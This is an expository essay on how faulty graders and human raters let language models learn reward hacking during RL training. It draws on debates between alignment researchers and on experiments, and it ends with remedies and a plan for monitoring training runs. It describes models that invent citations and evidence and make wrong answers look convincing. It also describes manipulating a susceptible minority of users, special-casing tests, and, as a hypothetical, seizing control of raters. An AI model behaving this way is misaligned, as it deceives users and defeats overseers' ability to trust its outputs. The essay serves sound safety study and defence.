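In 2015, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguished two systems that could label videos. One predicts the label a person would assign. The other matches descriptions to videos roughly as a person's brain does. Both label an ordinary video of an apple correctly, but they may differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. The first system would predict that some people take the money, while the second would detect no apple.

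Christiano expected a search for simple computer programs to favour the system that predicts people, and a search for small circuits to favour the other, presumably because a short program can run long enough to simulate a rater and a small circuit cannot. Davis's Simplicia draws the hopeful conclusion that which system a developer gets depends on the details of training, and that current language models seem to reason with human concepts more than they reason about human raters.

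Wentworth applies a similar distinction to goals. In the dialogue with Tyre, he expects a capable AI to have both a concept much like human happiness and a concept of the process that produces ratings. Whenever the action that would make people happiest in training differs from the one that would get the highest ratings, pursuing ratings earns more reward. He therefore expects the AI to end up pursuing ratings, even though it understands happiness well.

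After training, such an AI might find much more effective ways to get high ratings. Wentworth imagines it forcing raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button, or filling the ratings database with approvals. Tyre objected that developers could simulate these scenarios during training and punish the AI for acting this way. Wentworth replied that the AI could instead learn that mistreating simulated raters earns a bad rating from the real ones. That lesson would no longer restrain it once it could control the real raters.

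Tyre then found a tension in his own hopes. The AI has to generalise from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to something like "don't violate people's bodies", or it will find a harmful act that training left out. But it must not generalise further, to "do whatever the rating process rewards". The dialogue gives no argument for where generalisation would stop. Wentworth expects a very general intelligence to rely mostly on explicit models and search, which would make the further step more likely. Tyre points to GPT-4, which seemed to him both fairly general and closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics.

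Better ratings would narrow the gap between ratings and people's real interests without closing it. If raters knew everything, the two would match throughout training, so training would no longer favour an AI that pursues high ratings over one that pursues people's interests. But an AI could still learn either goal, and the two goals could diverge after training.

Wentworth also separates Yudkowsky's claim from his own. Item 20 is about what happens if a system maximises human ratings, but it doesn't establish that training on ratings produces such a system. The tolerance of label noise is mainly relevant to whether a model learns the raters' errors, which is only one step between a biased rating and a catastrophe.

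### Why the failures might go unnoticed

Simplicia's best argument is that language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, and training on human feedback only adjusts the result, usually with a KL penalty. She asks why GPT-4 didn't bribe or threaten its raters if it could think of doing so. Such behaviour would be a large departure from the policy it started with.

But a KL penalty doesn't strongly discourage rare behaviour, as the analysis of heavy-tailed errors showed. Suppose a behaviour that always wins approval replaces half of a model's responses, and the other responses win approval 30% of the time. The average reward rises by 0.35. With a weight of 0.04 on the KL divergence over whole responses, the penalty is about 0.065 if the behaviour started at 1% of responses and 0.25 if it started at one in a million. Both penalties are smaller than the gain in reward, so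 the objective still favours the change. The greater obstacle to learning a one-in-a-million behaviour is that training may never sample it, as the earlier growth models showed. Another of Davis's characters objects that threats and promises are common in web text, so staying close to a model of that text does not rule them out.

Wentworth's simpler answer was that threats and bribes from a chatbot are not a good way to get high ratings. He recalled a Boy Scouts leadership exercise in which each person tried to persuade a partner to open a closed fist. As he remembers it, only two people succeeded, one by paying a dollar on the spot and Wentworth by tricking his partner into thinking the exercise was over. Threats and empty promises failed. He expects models to learn the tricks that work on raters, which are harder to recognise than threats.

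He gives ordinary examples. If raters share a false belief, a model gets more reward by repeating it. If they have no time to check references, they approve of detailed citations whether or not the citations are real. If they judge advice as soon as they read it, the model gets no extra reward for accounting for consequences that appear years later.

Simplicia argues that developers can find and fix problems before AI becomes dangerous. Wentworth agrees that this can work for failures that developers notice. When human ratings are biased, though, the person who would notice the failure is often the person whose judgement is wrong. Simplicia cites a 2020 experiment in which weakening the KL penalty made a model's summaries first better and then worse, according to human raters. Wentworth objects that human ratings were the final measure, so the experiment couldn't detect cases where the raters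 were wrong.

Moya and colleagues prove a similar limit for automatic graders. If the grader's verdicts are the only information about correctness, even a complete record of training, including the prompts, responses, verdicts, parameters and gradients, can't show which accepted responses are right. For example, if a grader accepted 400 responses and half of them were wrong, training would go exactly the same way whichever half was wrong. The reasoning doesn't depend on who gives the verdicts, so it also applies to human ratings if nobody else checks them.

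Errors in ratings can still be detected. Wentworth suggests evaluating models with something better than the ratings used in training. The OpenAI experiment did this by having a weak model label questions whose answers the researchers knew. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a test of this kind with automatic graders and an exact measure of the true reward. One grader checked whether the features a model cited were sufficient to explain a decision. The model learned to cite eight features when only three mattered, which trivially passes the check. Its explanations stayed about as long as before, so their length wouldn't have revealed the exploit.

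Of the four kinds of grader error in that work, three caused problems that didn't show up in the proxy reward, and one did no harm. So an error that can't be detected from the training score may still be harmless, and Wentworth's argument needs evidence that raters' hidden errors are harmful.

### If reward is not what the AI wants

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects the assumption that an AI trained with rewards will pursue reward. Turner argues that reward changes the learner but need not become its goal. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computation led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The update strengthens a desire for reward only if thoughts about reward were already guiding the robot's actions.

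He answers the objection that training selects for policies with high reward by pointing to evolution. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't generally try to maximise the number of their descendants. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always goes with it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training favours a robot that wants reward no more than one that wants red objects.

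The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. A commenter on the Tyre–Wentworth dialogue found Turner's reasoning convincing for systems trained like ChatGPT, but not for AI that works more like a brain or that keeps finding and using new information. In 2022, Turner assumed that a system would have no knowledge of reward early in training. But now pretraining exposes language models to text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though still not the default.

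In a later essay, he separates two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In one, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that calculates it. In the other, often called *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to complete the task, such as writing a program that returns the expected test answers. He argues that nearly all the reward hacking seen so far is specification gaming and so doesn't contradict his 2022 claim. He also admits that behaviour rarely reveals the motive. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward, or it may have picked up the phrase from its training text.

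If Turner is right, there is much less reason to think that training a model on ratings would lead it to seize control of the raters. But that is no reason to tolerate repeated errors in the ratings. Random approvals, like Grader A's, don't favour one kind of wrong answer over another. But if raters repeatedly approve answers with invented citations, each reward strengthens the model's habit of inventing them. This happens whatever goals the model has, and even if it has none.

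Turner and Wentworth discussed this point in an exchange about training an AI to care about diamonds. In Turner's example, the trainer rewards the AI 99% of the time for approaching cut gems but only 90% of the time for uncut ones. He asked what was supposed to go wrong, beyond a mild preference for cut gems. Wentworth answered that the dangerous error is rewarding something the trainer would not want, such as approaching a convincing fake.

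Turner was not very worried even about that, because the AI would also get many rewards for finding diamonds in games and stories, where the fake plays no part. But rewards for real diamonds don't weaken a habit of approaching anything that looks like a diamond, because that habit earns them too. It earns different rewards from a habit of approaching only real diamonds only when the AI meets a fake.

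Say that convincing fakes appear in 5% of episodes and fool the rater with probability $f$. A fooled rater rewards approaching the fake, while a rater who spots it rewards leaving it alone. The habit of following appearances then has an average reward advantage of

$$0.05\,(2f - 1)$$

If fakes fool the rater 30% of the time, this is −0.02, and training favours real diamonds. At 90% it is +0.04, and training favours appearances, even though the rater is wrong in only 4.5% of all episodes. The sign changes at 50%, as it did for the classifiers. On fakes alone, $J$ is $1 - 2f$, which is also negative above 50%.

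In Turner's view, the harm may stay limited to the learned habit, whereas Wentworth expects a capable AI to look for new ways to fool the rater. Turner also argues that rewards have to be good only in the situations that training presents, not in every situation an AI could imagine. That standard is much easier, but the rewards don't meet it if convincing fakes usually fool the rater.

### Models trained to please human raters

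The oldest example in the dispute is a robot hand that Amodei and other researchers reported on in 2017. The hand trained against a reward model fitted to people's choices between video clips. It learned to appear to grasp a ball by holding itself between the ball and the camera. Wentworth sees this as an early case of a policy exploiting raters. Simplicia replies that the hand learned only from reward, unlike a language model, which first trains on a great deal of human text.

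Collecting all the ratings in advance doesn't avoid the problem. Tyre considered having people score a fixed set of outcomes so that no policy could adapt to the raters, but he realised that the policy would exploit the resulting reward model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, agents trained against a reward model that was frozen after training did much worse in three games than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them.

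Better evidence comes from language models evaluated by real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. The study used two tasks for which it had reliable answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

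Wen and colleagues trained the policies on automated rewards, not on verdicts from the people who later evaluated them. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest unit tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which people mostly checked programs with a few easy tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) about as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

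They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
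| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase therefore came from a change in how the wrong answers looked, not in which problems the model failed.

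In the first row of the table, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss between the two answers. With a false-positive rate of 65.1%, $J$ is positive only if the judges reject fewer than 35% of the right answers. A developer who had measured the judges on the original model would have greatly overestimated how informative their verdicts were later.

The judges' comments help explain the change. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers and made arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Some wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote. This is specification gaming in Turner's sense, and it doesn't require any intent to deceive.

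The size of the effect probably depends on the judges' working conditions. They had three minutes for each question, but the passage it was based on was about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words) and would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary 250 words a minute. They had ten minutes for each program. Longer reviews might catch more errors, although the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The result for programs also depends on a reward that Wen and colleagues designed to be as easy to satisfy as a hurried human judge.

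Still, Wentworth's objection to judging models only by human ratings does not apply to this experiment, which compares the ratings with known answers. The results also support part of Yudkowsky's claim, because raters' errors were regular enough that policies trained on a stand-in for human judgement learned to exploit the errors of people who took no part in the training. The outcome was well short of catastrophe, though, as the model became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

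An average over all raters can hide exploitation of a few of them. In 2024, Williams and colleagues reported that policies trained on user feedback can learn to target a small minority of susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users give a reward of 1 to manipulation and 0.5 to honest help, while everyone else gives 0 to manipulation and 0.8 to honest help. A policy that can tell the two groups apart then gets the most reward by manipulating the 2% and honestly helping everyone else.

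| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Manipulates everyone | 0.020 |
| Helps everyone | 0.794 |
| Manipulates only the susceptible 2% | 0.804 |

A policy that can't tell users apart earns far more reward by helping everyone than by manipulating everyone. Once it can recognise users susceptible to manipulation from what they write, manipulating them doubles the reward it gets from them. The average reward rises by only 0.01, and 98% of users see no change. The relevant error rate is therefore the raters' error rate within each group that the policy can recognise.

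### When reward hacking spreads beyond its task

Simplicia's prediction of a small loss also assumes that wrong ratings harm behaviour only on the tasks where they occur. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that learning to hack rewards can generalise to wider misbehaviour. If so, a developer can't limit the estimated harm from an exploitable error by counting the tasks on which the grader makes it. Turner's account makes this generalisation plausible, because a reward strengthens whatever led to an action, which may be a general tendency to cheat rather than one particular trick.

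*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), from a project Turner mentored, tested a related idea by giving GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it hacked in 28% of its responses.

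They then removed every hack from the training data. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, filtered these with a language model as judge and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples but deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking from the training prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they kept the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell.

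The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% included a plan to pass them and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Training therefore reinforced thinking about the tests, even though the final programs contained no special cases. Turner concluded that the reasons behind a rewarded action matter as well as the action.

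The "perfect labels" correctly identified special-casing but did not indicate whether the programs worked. One of the ten randomly chosen examples in the post is a program that was supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 1 for the list 0, 1, which is already in order. This doesn't undermine the result, because the researchers measured hacking, but it does mean that some of the work the model learned from was incorrect.

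The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so it isn't an example of a policy exploiting a reward. The researchers say their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today. They confirmed the effect only on these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them. Several readers asked for a version without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning caused the effect. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* objected that training and testing differed because the researchers removed hacks only from the training responses.

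The same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. A reader suggested that those two models had little left to learn about considering a hack, so the examples' honest endings influenced them more. In every model, however, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

The follow-up paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, found that models learned less specification gaming from flawed rewards when they were trained under prompts that encouraged misbehaviour more than the prompts that had produced the responses. The rewards stayed the same.

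## Choosing remedies and monitoring the training run

Most remedies for a faulty reward treat either random or exploitable errors and do little for the other kind. In their survey of remedies, Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested nearly all of them against a single kind of error, and that only seven studies had tried a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Some remedies for random errors make exploitable errors worse, so a developer needs to know which kind a grader makes before choosing a remedy.

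### More samples and repeated grading

If errors are random and $J$ is positive, the developer can compensate by using about $1/J^2$ times as many samples. Alternatively, the developer can grade each response several times and take the majority verdict, which raises $J$.

| Error rate of one grading | J, one grading | Samples needed | J, majority of three | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times | 0.94 | 1.1 times |
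| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 times | 0.57 | 3.1 times |

Grading each response three times instead of once triples the grading cost. With a 30% error rate, this still saves money overall if generating a response costs at least as much as grading it once. With a 10% error rate, it saves money only if generating a response costs more than about four times as much as grading it once.

Neither remedy works on an exploitable error. Extra samples make the policy more likely to produce a rare behaviour that triggers it. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million appears at least once in about 23% of runs with 256,000 samples, but in 64% of runs with four times as many.

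Voting can also do harm by making a trigger phrase more reliable. A phrase that fools a judge 80% of the time wins 90% of majority votes over three judgments. In the "python" experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a more reliable trigger made training collapse rather than progress slowly. Voting helps only against triggers that work less than half the time. For example, it cuts a 30% success rate to 22%.

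### Correcting the gradient

Cai and colleagues adjust the update instead of collecting more data. Their *backward correction* reverses the average effect of random errors by replacing the proxy reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{J}$$

This averages 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. Their *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the parameter change that would make a response more likely by

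$$w = r - (1 - \rho^-)$$

The weight averages 0 for right responses and $-J$ for wrong ones, so on average the update lowers the probability of wrong responses and has no direct effect on right ones. Because probabilities add up to 1, the probability that wrong responses lose goes to the right ones.

Take a grader that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, so that $J$ is 0.7.

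| | Accepted response | Rejected response | Average, right responses | Average, wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.70 |

The corrections add no information about which responses are right. The backward correction widens the average reward gap between right and wrong responses from 0.7 to 1, but it also widens the gap between accepted and rejected responses from 1 to 1.43, so the random part of the update grows by the same factor. Egashira and colleagues call Cai and colleagues' method "effectively a change in learning rate". The method can still be useful alongside a KL penalty, because random errors upset the balance between reward and penalty, and dividing by $J$ restores it.

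The forward correction subtracts the same constant from every reward, which leaves the expected update unchanged whatever the constant is. This is probably why it still works with poor estimates of the error rates. Accuracy hardly changed when Cai and colleagues supplied false-negative rates between 10% and 30% instead of the true 20%. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, because it then divided by too small a number.

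GRPO's usual normalisation cancels both corrections. In a group of four with one accepted response, that response has an advantage of 1.73 whether the rewards are the original 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore replace the group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing scale. For the forward correction, they also don't subtract the group's average.

They estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model, TinyV. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 responses, and TinyV overturns 6 of the 70 rejections it sees. Scaling up gives an estimated 60 wrongful rejections among all 700, and a false-negative rate of 60/360, or 17%. The estimate assumes that the checker accepts hardly any wrong answers and that TinyV overturns only wrongful rejections. Gupta and Joshi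 note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

The largest gains come from tests in which researchers injected the errors. In one, where the chance of rejecting a right answer depended on its format, Gupta and Joshi report an average score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. The October 2026 version of the paper by Cai and colleagues reports 31.9 with the correction, 17.6 without it, and 20.3 for the untrained model, so uncorrected training made the model slightly worse. These errors were systematic false negatives, which a policy can't exploit.

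With real graders, the correction improved accuracy over a rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points according to the survey, and by 1.4 to 2.4 points according to the newer version of the paper. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy rose from 31.6% to 33.7%. When the small model overturned rejections without the correction, accuracy fell to 30.1%. The benefit is less clear when models get eight attempts at each problem, because the correction beat the rule-based reward for only two of four models. The survey cites larger gains of up to 6.7 points for the correction by El Mansouri and colleagues.

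Both methods assume that errors are random. Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers were not random, because they came from a model's own mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on them even with the true noise rates. With the numbers in the table, the backward correction would give a reward of 1.29 to the model's usual mistake and −0.14 to the right answer, so training would still favour the mistake.

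The two corrections fail with Grader B in the same way, because they give every accepted response the same value, whether it solved the problem or only contained the phrase. Neither correction has been tested against an exploitable false positive.

### Repairing the grader

The most direct remedy for a systematic error is to remove its cause. Only re-checking the labels worked on the wrong reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites, which Zhang's audit can identify before training, removes about half of the undeserved rewards from weak suites. In another study, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. On tasks in which a model uses software tools, stricter graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. These repairs cover only the faults that somebody looked for.

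A developer can also replace a model judge with a more accurate one. In one study from the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy on a fixed set of responses is only a rough guide to how well a judge will work as a reward. The judge xVerify is far more accurate than the Math-Verify checker on such a set, yet using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

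A judge that reads free text has too many possible triggers to list. Li and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi describe, searched a judge's own output distribution for strings it wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. The average fell much further because a few bad runs had produced most of the errors. Fine-tuning also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets.

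The hardened judges still had triggers. A new search found strings that fooled them between 8.75% and 31% of the time. A string that works 31% of the time can still earn more reward than honest attempts at hard problems. The test also involved only one pairing of policy and judge. A developer who relies on hardening should expect to repeat it, each time using wrong answers from the current policy that the judge accepted.

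Hardening has nothing to remove if the grader's errors are random, since no string sets them off.

### Mixing in a trusted grader

Sometimes a trusted grader exists but is impractical to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use is enough by alternating their faulty graders with an exact checker. When they used the exact checker once every 10 steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" trigger, this schedule slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it; that required the exact checker every 2 steps. Over 500 steps of 256 responses each, checking every 2 steps takes 64,000 trusted gradings, compared with 12,800 for checking every 10.

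The growth model may explain why the interval matters so much. If the trusted grader handles a share $f$ of the steps, a wrong answer with the trigger earns $1-f$ on average. An honest attempt earns its success rate, so it does better than the trigger once that rate exceeds $1-f$. With a trusted grader every 10 steps, honest attempts have to succeed more than 90% of the time, and the policy may collapse long before it reaches that rate. With one every 2 steps, they have to succeed more than 50% of the time, which is also the threshold for a trigger that works half the time.

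Even when alternation prevented collapse, it usually didn't remove the trigger. The faulty grader's false-positive rate still rose to 100%, because the models learned to combine the trigger with correct work, which both graders reward. After that, the faulty grader accepted every response, so the models learned only from the trusted grader's steps. Using the trigger may also become dangerous again if the developer stops using the trusted grader, since wrong answers with the trigger would then earn the full reward.

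Using a perfect grader on every tenth step helps little against random errors. It would raise Grader A's average $J$ from 0.80 to 0.82.

Which problems receive trusted gradings may matter as much as how many do. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers rewarded models for agreeing with their own majority answer. Trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random.

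### Training against the worst plausible reward

Without a trusted grader, the developer can try to keep the policy close to behaviour that the proxy scores reliably. The usual method is a KL penalty, though it hardly restrains rare behaviour. An ensemble of reward models removes only the errors that its members don't share. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to maximise a lower bound on the true gain, which is the gain under the least favourable true reward that fits an assumed correlation with the proxy. This bound rises with the proxy gain (in standard deviations) and falls as the policy's $\chi^2$ distance from the reference policy grows.

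For example, Grader B's verdicts on the untrained policy's responses have a correlation of 0.98 with the truth. Two new policies could both earn the full proxy reward, one by giving only the right answers that the untrained policy sometimes gave, and the other by always writing the phrase.

| New policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Worst-case true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | +1.50 | 2.4 | +1.40 | +1.54 |
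| Always the phrase | +1.50 | 99 | −0.65 | −0.65 |

Ordinary training does not favor either policy. The worst-case objective rules out always writing the phrase, because only 1% of the original responses contained it, so a policy that always writes it is very far from the original policy.

The result depends on the assumed correlation. If the developer assumed 0.999, the phrase-only policy's gain under the objective would be 1.06. The guarantee also fails for anything the reference policy never does. Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results in five test environments than an earlier method, which penalises distance from the reference policy but treats the proxy as accurate. They add that their method depends on accurate estimates of how often each policy takes each action, which would be hard to obtain for a language model's long responses.

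This approach is needlessly cautious when errors are random. Grader A's individual verdicts correlate with the truth at only 0.77, so the objective would penalise movement nearly four times as heavily as it does for Grader B, relative to the proxy gain. But movement doesn't make Grader A's errors more common.

### What to measure during the run

The training reward can't show which remedy a run needs, because it counts wrongly accepted responses as successes. The developer should plot the true reward beside it, using fresh responses from the current policy to prompts outside the training set. Egashira and colleagues could check all 256 responses at every step because their exact checker took little compute. With an expensive trusted grader, the developer has to grade only a sample of the responses.

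Sampling accepted and rejected responses separately gives both error rates. Suppose the grader accepts 400 of 1,000 new responses. The trusted grader checks 100 of the accepted ones and finds 20 wrong, then checks 100 of the rejected ones and finds 5 right. Scaled to all 1,000 responses, that makes 80 false positives and 30 false negatives. So 350 responses are right (320 accepted and 30 rejected), and the true reward is 35% while the proxy reward is 40%. The false-positive rate is 80/650, or 12%, and the false-negative rate is 30/350, or 9%.

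The false-positive rate stays constant under random errors but rises when the policy learns to exploit a fault. The next table uses invented numbers to show three kinds of run. Each cell gives the proxy reward, the true reward and the false-positive rate, in per cent.

| Step | Delay | Plateau | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 / 20 / 10 | 24 / 20 / 5 | 21 / 20 / 1 |
| 100 | 38 / 35 / 10 | 78 / 45 / 60 | 44 / 30 / 20 |
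| 200 | 54 / 55 / 10 | 98 / 55 / 95 | 84 / 18 / 80 |
| 300 | 68 / 72 / 10 | 100 / 56 / 99 | 98 / 4 / 98 |
| 400 | 77 / 84 / 10 | 100 / 56 / 99 | 100 / 1 / 100 |

The grader in the delayed run flips 10% of its verdicts at random, which is why the proxy reward ends up below the true reward. The other two graders' only errors are false positives. By step 200 of the plateauing run, the grader accepts 98% of responses and learning has almost stopped. In the collapsing run, both rewards are still rising at step 100, and only the false-positive rate, which has risen from 1% to 20%, gives an early warning.

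A rising false-positive rate doesn't always require intervention. It reached 100% in the alternation experiments while the true reward improved. It can also rise because the policy has stopped making the mistakes that the grader catches. If only 2% of responses are wrong and the grader accepts half of them, 1% of all responses earn an undeserved reward, which is usually tolerable.

The checks have to be frequent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Checking every 100 steps could miss the start of the fastest cases, so checking every 20 steps is more sensible for runs of that kind.

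Some damage doesn't show up in the score on the training task. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with noisy rewards and found that its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. With the forward correction, it was 74.2%. Testing the model on a small set of unrelated questions would have revealed the drop. Accuracy over several attempts can also fall while accuracy on one attempt rises, so it is worth recording too. Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is going well.

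Automated detectors can help review the responses, but they miss many hacks. When a language model compared ten transcripts at a time instead of judging each alone, its score for spotting planted coding hacks rose from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. For hacks that depended on the meaning of the code, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4.

The policy may also learn to fool the trusted grader. In another study from the survey, policies trained with reasoning models as judges produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used to check them. The developer should therefore keep the monitoring grader out of training and compare some of its verdicts with exact answers or careful human review.

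### Continue, correct, repair or stop

At each check, the developer can go through four options in order.

1. Continue if the true reward is rising fast enough and the false-positive rate is steady. An error that the policy isn't exploiting seldom justifies interrupting the run.
2. Correct for random errors if the true reward is rising too slowly, the false-positive rate is steady and no feature of the responses predicts the errors. If $J$ is clearly above zero, add samples or repeat the grading, and consider a gradient correction if the run uses a KL penalty. If $J$ is near or below zero, the grader needs repair instead.
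3. Pause and repair the grader if the true reward falls, if it levels off while the proxy reward approaches its maximum, or if undeserved rewards are becoming common. Read the wrong answers that the grader accepts, find the trigger and remove the fault. Then resume from a checkpoint saved before the trigger spread. A collapsed policy recovers slowly even with a perfect grader, because at 1% accuracy a group of 16 responses contains a right answer only 15% of the time, compared with 97% at 20% accuracy.
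4. Stop if the grader is beyond repair and enough trusted gradings would cost too much. Keep the checkpoint with the highest true reward, which in the collapsing run above is the one from step 100, when the proxy reward was only 44%.
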